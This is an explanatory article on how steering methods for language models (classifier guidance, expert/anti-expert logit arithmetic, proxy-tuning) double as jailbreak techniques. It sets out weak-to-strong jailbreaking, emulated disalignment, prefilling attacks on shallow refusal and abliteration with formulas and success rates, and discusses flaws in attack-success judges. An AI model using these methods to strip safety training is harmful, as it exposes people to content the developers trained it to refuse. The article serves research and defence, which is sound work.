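# How methods for steering language model output serve both alignment and attack

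## How a model's output is steered, and what counts as an attack

Controllable generation means making a language model produce text that meets an added requirement, such as a topic, a tone, a format or the absence of toxicity. Researchers developed most of its methods to make models more useful or less offensive without the expense of retraining them. A jailbreak is any technique that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The two subjects began in separate literatures, but a harmful answer is also text with a required property, and the mathematics that makes it less likely can often make it more likely.

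### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model, almost always a type of neural network called a transformer, turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's list based on the tokens that came before. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while the model runs.

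After the last layer the network computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summing over every token v

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, so a control method can substantially change a model's output just by adding numbers to its logits.

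Software around the model then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for choosing each token. Greedy search always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a temperature setting has flattened or sharpened the distribution. Under sampling, the same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, which makes successful attacks harder to count.

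Developers first make a base model by pretraining a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a dangerous question by answering it or by writing more questions like it. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies and on ratings of replies, which produces an aligned model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The aligned model still generates text by predicting the next token, but the further training has changed the probabilities so that the opening words of a refusal are the likely continuation of a harmful request.

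*Jailbroken* (2023) traces the failures of this training to two causes. First, safety competes with the training's other goals, above all helpfulness, and an attacker can exploit the conflict. Second, pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same two causes and reports experimental support for the second.

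### Control as reweighting

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wrote down the general form of control when they steered a model with small attribute classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to have a given property. If p(x) is the model's own probability for a text x, and p(a | x) is the classifier's estimate that x has attribute a, then Bayes' rule gives

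p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) · p(x)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the product of the two terms is rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The model provides fluency and knowledge, while the control term favors text that meets the requirement.

In practice the multiplication usually happens token by token. Take three candidate next words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a classifier that gives the resulting text a 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 chance of being non-toxic. After multiplying and rescaling, the three words stand at about 14%, 64% and 21%. Now put in the classifier's estimates that the text is toxic, which are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The first word rises to 93%. Nothing else in the procedure changed. (The token-by-token version is only an approximation, since the classifier has to judge a text that is not finished.)

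Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so one line covers a large family of methods:

new z(w) = z(w) + λ · c(w)

Here c(w) is the control term for token w, and λ is its strength. Setting λ = 0 gives the original model. For a classifier, c is the logarithm of the classifier's estimate. In contrastive decoding, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate family, c is the difference between the logits of two models, or of one model under two conditions. In constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a fixed rule on the output's form, c is zero for permitted tokens and minus infinity for the rest. Putting a minus sign in front of λ reverses the effect of a classifier or a pair of models, but it gives no sensible result for a blocking rule, which can only be reversed by writing a different rule.

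Safety training has the same shape. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a reward r(x) scores each reply and a penalty, the KL divergence, grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best possible solution to that problem:

π*(x) = (1/Z) · π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, Z is the rescaling factor, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A small β lets the reward dominate. Ideally, then, an aligned model's distribution is the starting model's distribution multiplied by a control term, which is now stored in the weights instead of in a separate program. A real network only approximates this optimum, and not all safety training uses reinforcement learning. Still, the equation explains why ideas move so easily between alignment and steering, because both multiply a distribution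 by a preference.

### Where control enters, and who can apply it

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) divides control at the time of use by whether it works through prompts, hidden activations or decoding, and Wang and colleagues use the same division two years later. It is useful to split decoding into adding to logits and forbidding tokens, because the two behave differently when reversed. It also helps to include changes to the weights as another kind of control.

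The methods a person can use depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, a person can read and change the model's weights and activations, as anyone can with an open-weight model on their own hardware. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user sends text and gets text back, with whatever extra controls the provider offers.

| Place | What changes | Typical use | Access needed |
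|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text before the reply | Instructions, or wording that a program searches for | Hosted is enough, though some searches need white-box access to a model |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers, by adding a steering vector | More or less of a behaviour, such as refusal | White-box |
| Logits | The scores before softmax | Topic, tone, detoxification | White-box, or a provider that exposes the scores |
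| Allowed tokens | The list of permitted next tokens | Output in a fixed format | White-box, or a provider that offers the feature |
| Weights | The network itself | Safety training, or its removal | White-box, or a provider that sells fine-tuning |

Changing the logits or the set of allowed tokens applies the reweighting formula directly. A prompt or steering vector also shifts the logits, but nobody chooses the shift itself, so its side effects are harder to predict. The two kinds of access are also not fully separate, because an attack developed on an open-weight model sometimes works on a hosted one, which researchers call transfer.

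### From detoxification to attack

Researchers first controlled output by training a separate model for each attribute. This became impractical as models grew, and from 2019 they turned to steering a fixed model. That year's plug-and-play method was designed to control topic and sentiment and to reduce toxicity. DExperts (2021) used a pair of small models to steer toxicity and sentiment. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (December 2022) lists eighteen works that control a fixed model, either by biasing its token distribution or by optimising the text or the hidden activations.

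Attack papers began using these tools in 2023, once safety-trained chat models were in wide use and attackers had refusals to overcome. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly built on the earlier work by defining the search for an attack as ordinary controllable generation with one added constraint, that the text must succeed as an attack. Direct edits to the weights also appeared in 2024. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes how people can edit safety training out of a released model when its weights are public, and how fully automated tools now do this.

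Steering research has also borrowed from attack research. Dathathri and colleagues based part of their classifier objective on earlier adversarial work, including a 2019 attack that made GPT-2 produce racist text, and then used their method to counter that same attack.

### Counting successful attacks

The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model is judged to have fulfilled. The judge may be a person, another language model or a check for listed phrases, and the choice of judge can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

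Keyword judges check replies for refusal phrases. The one in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a success if it contains none of 30 such phrases, is not an error message and is at least ten characters long. This method is free and instant, which helps with some 215,000 replies to label. But it can count a useless reply as a success, such as one that repeats one word for a page or refuses in another language. It can also miss a success when a reply contains a refusal phrase but still provides the harmful content.

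Both errors can affect many responses. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) reports a success rate against GPT-4 of 96.4% by keyword matching and 69.2% by a model judge. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) tests 520 requests on a Qwen3 model and reports a lower rate by keyword matching (38.65%) than by a model judge (72.69%). Because the gap can run in either direction, no fixed correction can convert one kind of figure into the other.

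Young compared refusal counts from keyword matching over the first 100 tokens with those from WildGuard, an automatic safety judge, on 42 models whose refusal he had removed or weakened. The two methods agreed on average, but on individual models they differed by about 7 points, in either direction. Over full replies, keyword matching gave 8.4 points more refusals, since long compliant answers often carry a disclaimer near the end. Replies that don't refuse are also not always harmful. A second classifier found harm in only about three quarters of the replies that WildGuard had not marked as refusals. Young had no human labels of his own, but he cites a comparison in which agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.37 for keywords, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges.

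The accuracy of model judges depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one. It matched the human labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, and misclassified 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% accuracy on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported there were false.

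*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested four judges against 6,642 human labels on the output of four open-weight models and found them barely better than chance on average. Sampling explains part of the gap. The labellers saw only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. They found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, about one in five. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Although the result doesn't mean that judges fail on everything, it does mean that a reported success can be weak evidence, especially for attacks that keep trying until a judge labels a reply harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

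Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the effect of such errors into a formula. Let α be the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and miscounts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%, which makes the second system look safer although both are equally vulnerable.

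The number of tries affects a success rate as much as the judge does. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an older comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023, in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first figure counted a request as fulfilled if the best of 392 replies succeeded, while the second used a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When they sampled 50 replies to each unmodified harmful request on the 7B version, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study, with a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model that samples its replies. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Differences within one study, with the same judge and number of tries, are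 more reliable, though the judge can still favour one method.

### Three claims about steering and attack

People who worry that steering research helps attackers may mean any of three claims, and each requires separate evidence.

The symmetry claim is that a method which steers toward a property can steer away from it equally well. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged something close to this in 2019, when they noted that nearly the same mechanism could produce more toxic text. Similar gains in both directions, with a similar loss of fluency, would support the claim, while a method that works well in only one direction would be evidence against it.

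The backfire claim, which is stronger, is that the better a model is aligned, the more harmful it becomes when someone reverses its alignment. This is close to what some philosophers and computer scientists call the alignment paradox. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) found such a pattern, except in the most strongly aligned models it tested. The claim would gain support if, among otherwise similar models, the better-aligned ones were more harmful after reversal, and it would be undermined if they were equally or less harmful.

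One claim is that progress in steering methods reduces the money, computing, skill or access an attacker needs. It would gain support if a steering method let attackers reach a given success rate with fewer of these resources, and lose support if they still needed as much or if an unrelated method already required as little. Showing that a method is perfectly reversible isn't enough to settle this, because the method saves an attacker nothing if asking the same question fifty times works about as well.

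## Attribute classifiers that push text toward or away from a property

Attribute classifiers are the simplest test of the claim that the same steering methods serve both alignment and attack, because a single classifier can push text toward or away from a property. A classifier that gives a text an 80% probability of being toxic also gives it a 20% probability of being non-toxic, and whoever runs the method chooses which probability to use.

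### Steering by gradient

Dathathri and colleagues called their method the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) because the classifier plugs into a finished model without retraining it. They used a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model from 2019. The classifier for topics was just a list of words, while the one for sentiment and toxicity was a single trained layer that took GPT-2's activations as input and had about a thousand parameters per attribute.

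PPLM repeats four steps for every token:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far and stores activations, H, on which later tokens depend. The classifier estimates p(a | x) for the text plus its likely next token.
2. The program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in H would affect log p(a | x). It then moves H a small step in the direction that raises the estimate, usually three to ten times.
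3. A second term in the same calculation penalises the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the shifted model and those of the original. This keeps the text fluent.
4. The network computes new logits from the shifted activations. The program blends the new probabilities with the old ones, samples a token and starts again.

With ΔH for the total shift, α for the step size and γ for a scaling constant, the update in the second step is

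ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

To steer away from toxicity, the program follows the negative gradient of a toxicity classifier.

Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, reduce the objective to two terms, which amount to

loss = −log p(a | y) + Σ KL(original ‖ shifted), summing over the tokens of the text y

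Their printed formula has a minus sign before the KL term, which would reward drift, but their description makes clear that it is a penalty. They used the same kind of steering to rewrite existing texts into test cases for other models, then trained those models on the rewritten texts to make them more robust.

Without the fluency term, following the gradient soon produces nonsense that scores well on the classifier. Too large a step has the same effect even with the term. At the highest strengths, GPT-2 steered toward science wrote the word "experiment" over and over. At moderate strength, steering raised the share of GPT-2's passages that human raters judged on topic from 11% to 47%, while average fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

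### Reweighting the next token

PPLM is slow, since each token needs several passes through the network in both directions. Two later methods leave the activations alone and multiply the next-token probabilities directly. Suppose that three tokens could come next:

| Next token | Model's probability | Classifier's toxicity estimate | Steered away from toxicity | Steered toward toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
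| First | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Before rescaling, steering away from toxicity gives the three tokens values of 0.45, 0.06 and 0.14, which add up to 0.65. Steering toward toxicity gives them 0.05, 0.24 and 0.06, which add up to 0.35. After rescaling, the second token's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.09 when steering away from toxicity and rises from 0.30 to 0.69 when steering toward it.

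In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property, whereas an ordinary classifier assesses only the text so far. They cut each labelled training text at every possible point and gave every fragment the label of the whole. When steered toward space, for instance, GPT-2 wrote about "a mysterious ship" because the phrase made "Earth", a word on the topic's list, likely to follow, although "ship" was not on the list. In paired comparisons, raters found 74% of FUDGE's passages on topic and 45% of PPLM's. The full set of 420 passages took FUDGE 15 minutes and PPLM a few hours.

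FUDGE also needs less access to the model than PPLM does. It uses only the logits, whereas PPLM needs gradients, which the hosted GPT-3 did not provide at the time. To reduce computation, FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, dealt with speed in another way. An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. GeDi's guide is instead a small language model that can write both kinds of text, depending on a label at the start. Running it once with the desired label c and once with the opposite label c̄ gives two probabilities for every candidate, and Bayes' rule turns them into a classification:

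P(c | x) = P(c) · P(x | c) / [P(c) · P(x | c) + P(c̄) · P(x | c̄)]

Methods that pair an expert model with an anti-expert rely on a similar contrast. GeDi raises this estimate to a power greater than one before multiplying. With a power of two, the second token in the example would fall to 0.02 or rise to 0.89. Guiding a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 this way took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 with no guidance and 3.116 with PPLM. Swapping the labels is enough to reverse the guide, because it already includes a working model of toxic text.

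### Detoxification and its reversal

Dathathri and colleagues tested detoxification using the computer-optimised trigger strings from the 2019 attack on GPT-2. Four volunteers labelled the passages for toxicity. With the triggers, 63.6% of GPT-2's passages were toxic on average, and PPLM cut this to 4.6%.

The effect was much weaker on ordinary prompts. On three prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, toxic passages fell from 15 to 10 out of 150. They rose on one of the three, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test is good evidence that a classifier can counter an attack that has made toxicity common, but everyday toxicity was too rare to measure with 50 samples per prompt. GeDi's results offer some evidence on this, because Krause and colleagues used prompts that were likely to provoke aggressive text without being openly toxic. Human ratings of toxicity fell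 from 1.45 to between 1.13 and 1.17 on a three-point scale, with no loss of quality.

Dathathri and colleagues warned about malicious use both beside these results and in a section on ethics. In the ethics section, they called the potential for misuse inherent to general-purpose technologies and judged that their work would create more value than risk. Yang and Klein reached a similar view. Neither team tested how well its method could produce toxic text.

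By then, a reversal had already happened by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. The penalty therefore keeps a harmful model's output readable, just as it does for a helpful model.

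Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, used classifiers to build an attack into a model's weights. They trained a summariser to work normally unless an article mentioned a chosen name, which made it produce a slanted summary. They had no slanted summaries to train on, so they took classifiers from a public library, froze them and added their scores to the training objective. A classifier normally takes words as input, but a summariser in training outputs probabilities, so they gave the classifier a probability-weighted average of word vectors at each position. This let the gradient flow back through the classifier into the summariser.

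The share of summaries that the classifier rated as positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the name appeared, and was 40.3% when it didn't. When the target was a toxicity classifier, the toxic share rose from 31.3% to 48.9%. That classifier came from Detoxify, an open project for detecting toxic comments, but here it was used to train a model to produce toxic text. Overlap with human-written summaries, a standard measure of quality, fell by only about 1.5 points from 41.7. Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor and was meant to finish in less than 24 hours.

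These figures probably overstate the attack's success, because the same classifier was used to train the model and to evaluate it. The classifier also rated nearly a third of the original model's summaries of BBC news articles as toxic, which suggests that its threshold was low. The attack often failed even so. Some news can't be summarised in a way that is both coherent and positive, and adding a slant reduced accuracy far more in translation than in summarisation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built a defence, which inserts candidate names into test articles and checks whether any of them changes the output unusually strongly. It found the right name among 40 companies, but it only works if the defender's list includes that name.

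The best-known reversal of this kind comes from drug discovery. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, while preparing a conference talk on misuse, changed their software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, it had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Nobody made any of them. As a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out, the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that the molecules were toxic. It is also only partial evidence that such a reversal takes little effort, because the researchers already had the software and long experience with it.

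### Does a classifier guide equally well both ways?

No study here tested toxicity in both directions on the same model, but three did so for sentiment:

| Study | Measure | Unsteered | Steered toward positive | Steered toward negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | Passages that raters matched to the target | 3.7% positive, 34.8% negative | 74.8% positive | 72.6% negative |
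| Krause and colleagues | Raters' positivity score, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.65 to 3.85 | 1.85 to 1.98 |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Summaries that the classifier matched to the target | 41.2% positive, 58.8% negative | 65.3% positive | 73.6% negative |

Steering works in both directions, but the gains are unequal and neither direction is consistently easier. PPLM reached almost the same level for both sentiments from very different starting points. Those figures include choosing the best of several samples; the gradient alone raised the positive share by 38 points and the negative share by only 3. GeDi, by contrast, moved text about twice as far toward negative as toward positive. In the summariser, the positive gain was larger (24 points against 15), but there was also more room for it, and the classifier closed about 40% of the available gap in both directions.

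The loss of quality was more one-sided, with most of it occurring when the methods steered toward negative text. PPLM's fluency score fell by 0.43 when it steered toward negative text and by 0.08 toward positive. With the more forceful of GeDi's two guides, the score for how much the output read like a book fell by 0.56 toward negative and 0.07 toward positive. The samples were small (45 passages per sentiment for PPLM and 50 prompts for GeDi), so I wouldn't read much into the exact size of these drops.

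The two sums in the worked example, 0.65 and 0.35, help explain the inequality. They are the classifier's estimates of the model's own chances of continuing with non-toxic and toxic text. The rarer a property is, the further steering has to move the model to produce it. If a model writes toxic text once in a thousand times, a perfect classifier has to multiply the probability of toxic texts by 1,000 to make them certain, but removing them raises the probability of other texts by only about 0.1%. An attacker who reverses a classifier on a well-aligned model therefore has to change the model's output much more than the defender did. Shortcuts can make this impossible. FUDGE, for example, can't steer toward a token outside the 200 most likely.

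So the symmetry claim holds for the formula but only loosely for the results. The evidence also comes from GPT-2 and a small summariser, neither of which had safety training to overcome.

### From guide to reward

Developers now mostly apply a learned score during training instead of at every token during generation. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats this as the same Bayesian reweighting, with the classifier replaced by a reward model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. Training takes more computation at the start, but the finished model runs at normal speed. A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

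Training of this kind makes bad text rarer without eliminating it, because the factor exp(r/β) in the equation for safety training is never zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tests RePULSe, a training method that directly targets the remaining bad outputs. At a similar average reward, RePULSe made these outputs less likely than a reinforcement-learning baseline did. With a KL penalty, though, making bad outputs even rarer in a fully trained model lowers its average reward.

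The same scores can guide a search for attacks. Much of this work is red teaming, in which developers attack a model to find its failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote test questions for a chatbot, and a classifier scored the replies for offensiveness. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains the attacking model, using a judge's score of the target's replies as the reward. *Active Attacks* (2025) uses a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and reports that simply maximising it yields a few attacks repeated many times. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) bases its training rewards on scores of both the attacker's prompts and the target's replies.

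A better safety classifier can therefore give attackers a better objective to optimize for. Withholding it might not offer much protection, however, because an attacker can prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge instead.

Developers and attackers also both risk over-optimising a learned score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this problem using a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. A KL penalty let the learned score climb higher for a given distance from the original model, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Over-optimisation can leave a developer with replies that only look helpful, or an attacker with replies that only look harmful. This may help explain why the attack mentioned earlier fell from first place to last once false alarms were corrected.

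## Combining the predictions of several models

GeDi's guide was one small language model that could write under either of two opposite labels. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models and dropped the classification step. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments to make an expert, and another on toxic comments to make an anti-expert. At every token, the method adds the difference between their logits to the logits of an untouched GPT-2:

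new z(w) = z(w) + α · [z⁺(w) − z⁻(w)]

Before rescaling, this multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. If the expert gives a word 2% and the anti-expert gives it 8%, the word's weight falls to a quarter with α = 1 and to a sixteenth with α = 2. Both models also learned the general style of online comments, but whatever they have in common cancels out in the ratio.

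Liu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, GeDi for 22% and DExperts for 13%. DExperts also reduced fluency less than GeDi did. Human raters saw a smaller difference between DExperts and GPT-2, judging DExperts less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic. DExperts matched GeDi with only about 650 comments per model and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor.

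The DExperts team tried both signs of α for sentiment. On neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continued positively half the time, they got 94% positive text with one sign and 96% negative text with the other, with almost the same loss of fluency. No classifier method in the previous section came this close to the symmetry claim. The results were less symmetric when the prompt had the opposite sentiment to the target. Steering turned 64% of the continuations of positive prompts negative, but only 36% of the continuations of negative prompts positive. Without steering, GPT-2 almost never produced the target sentiment in either case, so a difference in starting points can't explain the gap. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a positive text negative than the reverse. They didn't try to make text more toxic, though they warned that others could use such methods to generate hateful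 text.

### Carrying tuning from a small model to a large one

A company that releases a base model together with its aligned version has, in effect, published an anti-expert and an expert. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family from Meta, to steer the larger base models of the same family:

large base + (small aligned − small base)

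This method, called proxy-tuning, cut the toxic share of the 70-billion-parameter base model's output on a test of hateful prompts from 67% to zero. Averaged over five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety, it closed 88% of the gap between that base model and Meta's own aligned version (91% for the 13-billion model). It did worst on arithmetic problems, raising accuracy from 10% to 32%, while direct training raised it to 52%. But on questions that invite common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model gave more truthful answers than the directly trained one. Safety and manner seem to transfer from a small model more easily than skill.

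Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had already given a theory of the same sum, which they called emulated fine-tuning. They rearranged the equation for safety training to give the reward, with β and a constant folded into r:

r(x) = log π_tuned(x) − log π_base(x)

Anyone who can see both models' probabilities can calculate a reward from them, even if the developer never published one. This calculation works for any pair of models, however their developers trained them, so it proves little by itself. It matters more whether a reward calculated from a small pair still works on a large model. Across three model families, combining the small pair's reward with a large model delivered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from replacing the small aligned model with the large one, though it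 improved helpfulness less.

Mitchell and colleagues also trained one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed the two rewards in proportions they chose at run time. Adjusting the proportions smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining, so whoever runs such a system can set how harmless it is by changing one number.

### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

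In proxy-tuning, the large model is unaligned and the expert is safe. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, swapped the roles. Their large model is aligned, and their expert is a small model that they fine-tuned to answer harmful requests:

large aligned + α · (small unsafe − small aligned)

The attacker still has to fine-tune something, but only a small model. Running two 7-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion one adds about 20% to the computation. Zhao and colleagues tested five models from 2023 on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

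| Large model | Success rate before | Success rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |

On a second dataset, the rates were 99% or 100% for all five models. But three of them complied with most harmful requests even without the attack, so only the two Llama 2 models were a real test of it.

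The small unsafe model also complied with 96.5% of the requests on its own, so the large model mostly gives an attacker better answers rather than more of them. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues had a separate model score how harmful each reply was. The score rose from 3.36 for the small model alone to 3.90 for the attacked 70B model, and the two models' replies overlapped little in wording. On a broader benchmark, the score rose from 2.29 to 3.32.

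Success rates also exaggerate the advantage over simpler attacks. Trying different sampling settings and keeping the best succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on the 13B model and 61% to 80% on the 70B model, but the replies scored much lower for harm (below 1.9 on the 70B model).

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the choice of small model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned unsafe model with an ordinary base model, the success rate on AdvBench dropped to 40% against the 13B model and 36% against the 70B model. A fine-tuned model with only 1.3 billion parameters reached 74% against the 70B model.

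The formula adds scores token by token, so all the models must use the same vocabulary, and the attacker must see the large model's logits. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) loosens the vocabulary requirement by combining models by the byte instead of the token. It used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to tune Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer, and the result beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. That experiment transferred ordinary, helpful training, but the same arithmetic could be applied to harmful training. The need for logits is harder to get around, because hosted services restrict what they reveal. Proxy-tuning has worked on GPT-3.5 with only the five highest log probabilities at each step, though the goal there was to update the model's knowledge of recent events, not to overcome refusals.

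### Shallow refusal

A small model can redirect a much larger one because the predictions of safe and unsafe models differ mainly at the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues gave a safe and an unsafe Llama 2 model the same harmful questions and the same partial answers, then compared their predictions for the next token. The KL divergence between the predictions was high at first and fell as the answer grew. As it falls, the ratio of the two small models' probabilities approaches 1 and has less effect on the large model's output. After the small models have steered the opening, the large model generates most of the rest from its own knowledge.

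Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same pattern when they compared the aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. When they started a base model's reply with a few words of refusal, it usually went on refusing. Depending on the wording, the rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama 2, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. When they started the aligned Llama 2's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with forty tokens.

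Because token probabilities multiply, training can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first token. Qi and colleagues argue that nothing in standard training discourages this shortcut. The example replies that people write for training don't begin with harmful advice and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

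To deepen the alignment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary requests mixed with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Afterwards, the attack that supplied five tokens worked 3% of the time instead of 42%, and the one that supplied forty worked 4.5% instead of 57%. Attacks that used optimised prompts also succeeded less often (19% on AdvBench, down from 66%), as did those that exploited sampling settings. The model lost little usefulness. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though often less so than before. These are strong results for so little training, and they suggest that shallow refusal comes from standard safety training rather than from a limit on what models can learn.

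Llama 2 is old, but researchers still report the problem. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes current alignment as shallow, and trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it answers. The difference between the aligned and unaligned models then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first words of a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model with shallow refusals can still carry information about harm in its activations. In its experiments, researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as the reply got longer, even though the difference no longer affected the models' behavior.

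### Emulated disalignment

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking requires training an unsafe model. *Emulated Disalignment* instead uses only a base model and its aligned version. It starts with the reward from emulated fine-tuning, which is the logarithm of the aligned model's probability for a reply minus the logarithm of the base model's. Safety training makes safe replies more likely and harmful ones less likely, so this reward should be high for safe replies and low for harmful ones. Tests on human-labelled replies to harmful questions confirmed this for all four model families in the study.

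An attacker wants the reward to be low. Replacing r with −a · r in the equation for safety training, where a sets the strength of the reversal, gives

π_dis(x) ∝ π_base(x) · exp(−a · r(x)) = π_base(x)^(a+1) / π_align(x)^a

In logits, this is (1 + *a*) times the base model's score minus *a* times the aligned model's score. DExperts had a version of the same form that used only an anti-expert to remove toxicity, and here the aligned model is the anti-expert.

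To see how alignment can backfire, take a = 1 and suppose that a model can only comply or refuse. A base model that complies with probability 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of complying. The formula squares these odds and divides them by the aligned model's odds:

| Aligned model's chance of complying | Its odds | Odds after reversal | Chance of complying after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no safety training) | 4 | 16 / 4 = 4 | 0.80 |
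| 0.50 (weakly aligned) | 1 | 16 / 1 = 16 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 (strongly aligned) | 1/9 | 16 × 9 = 144 | 0.99 |

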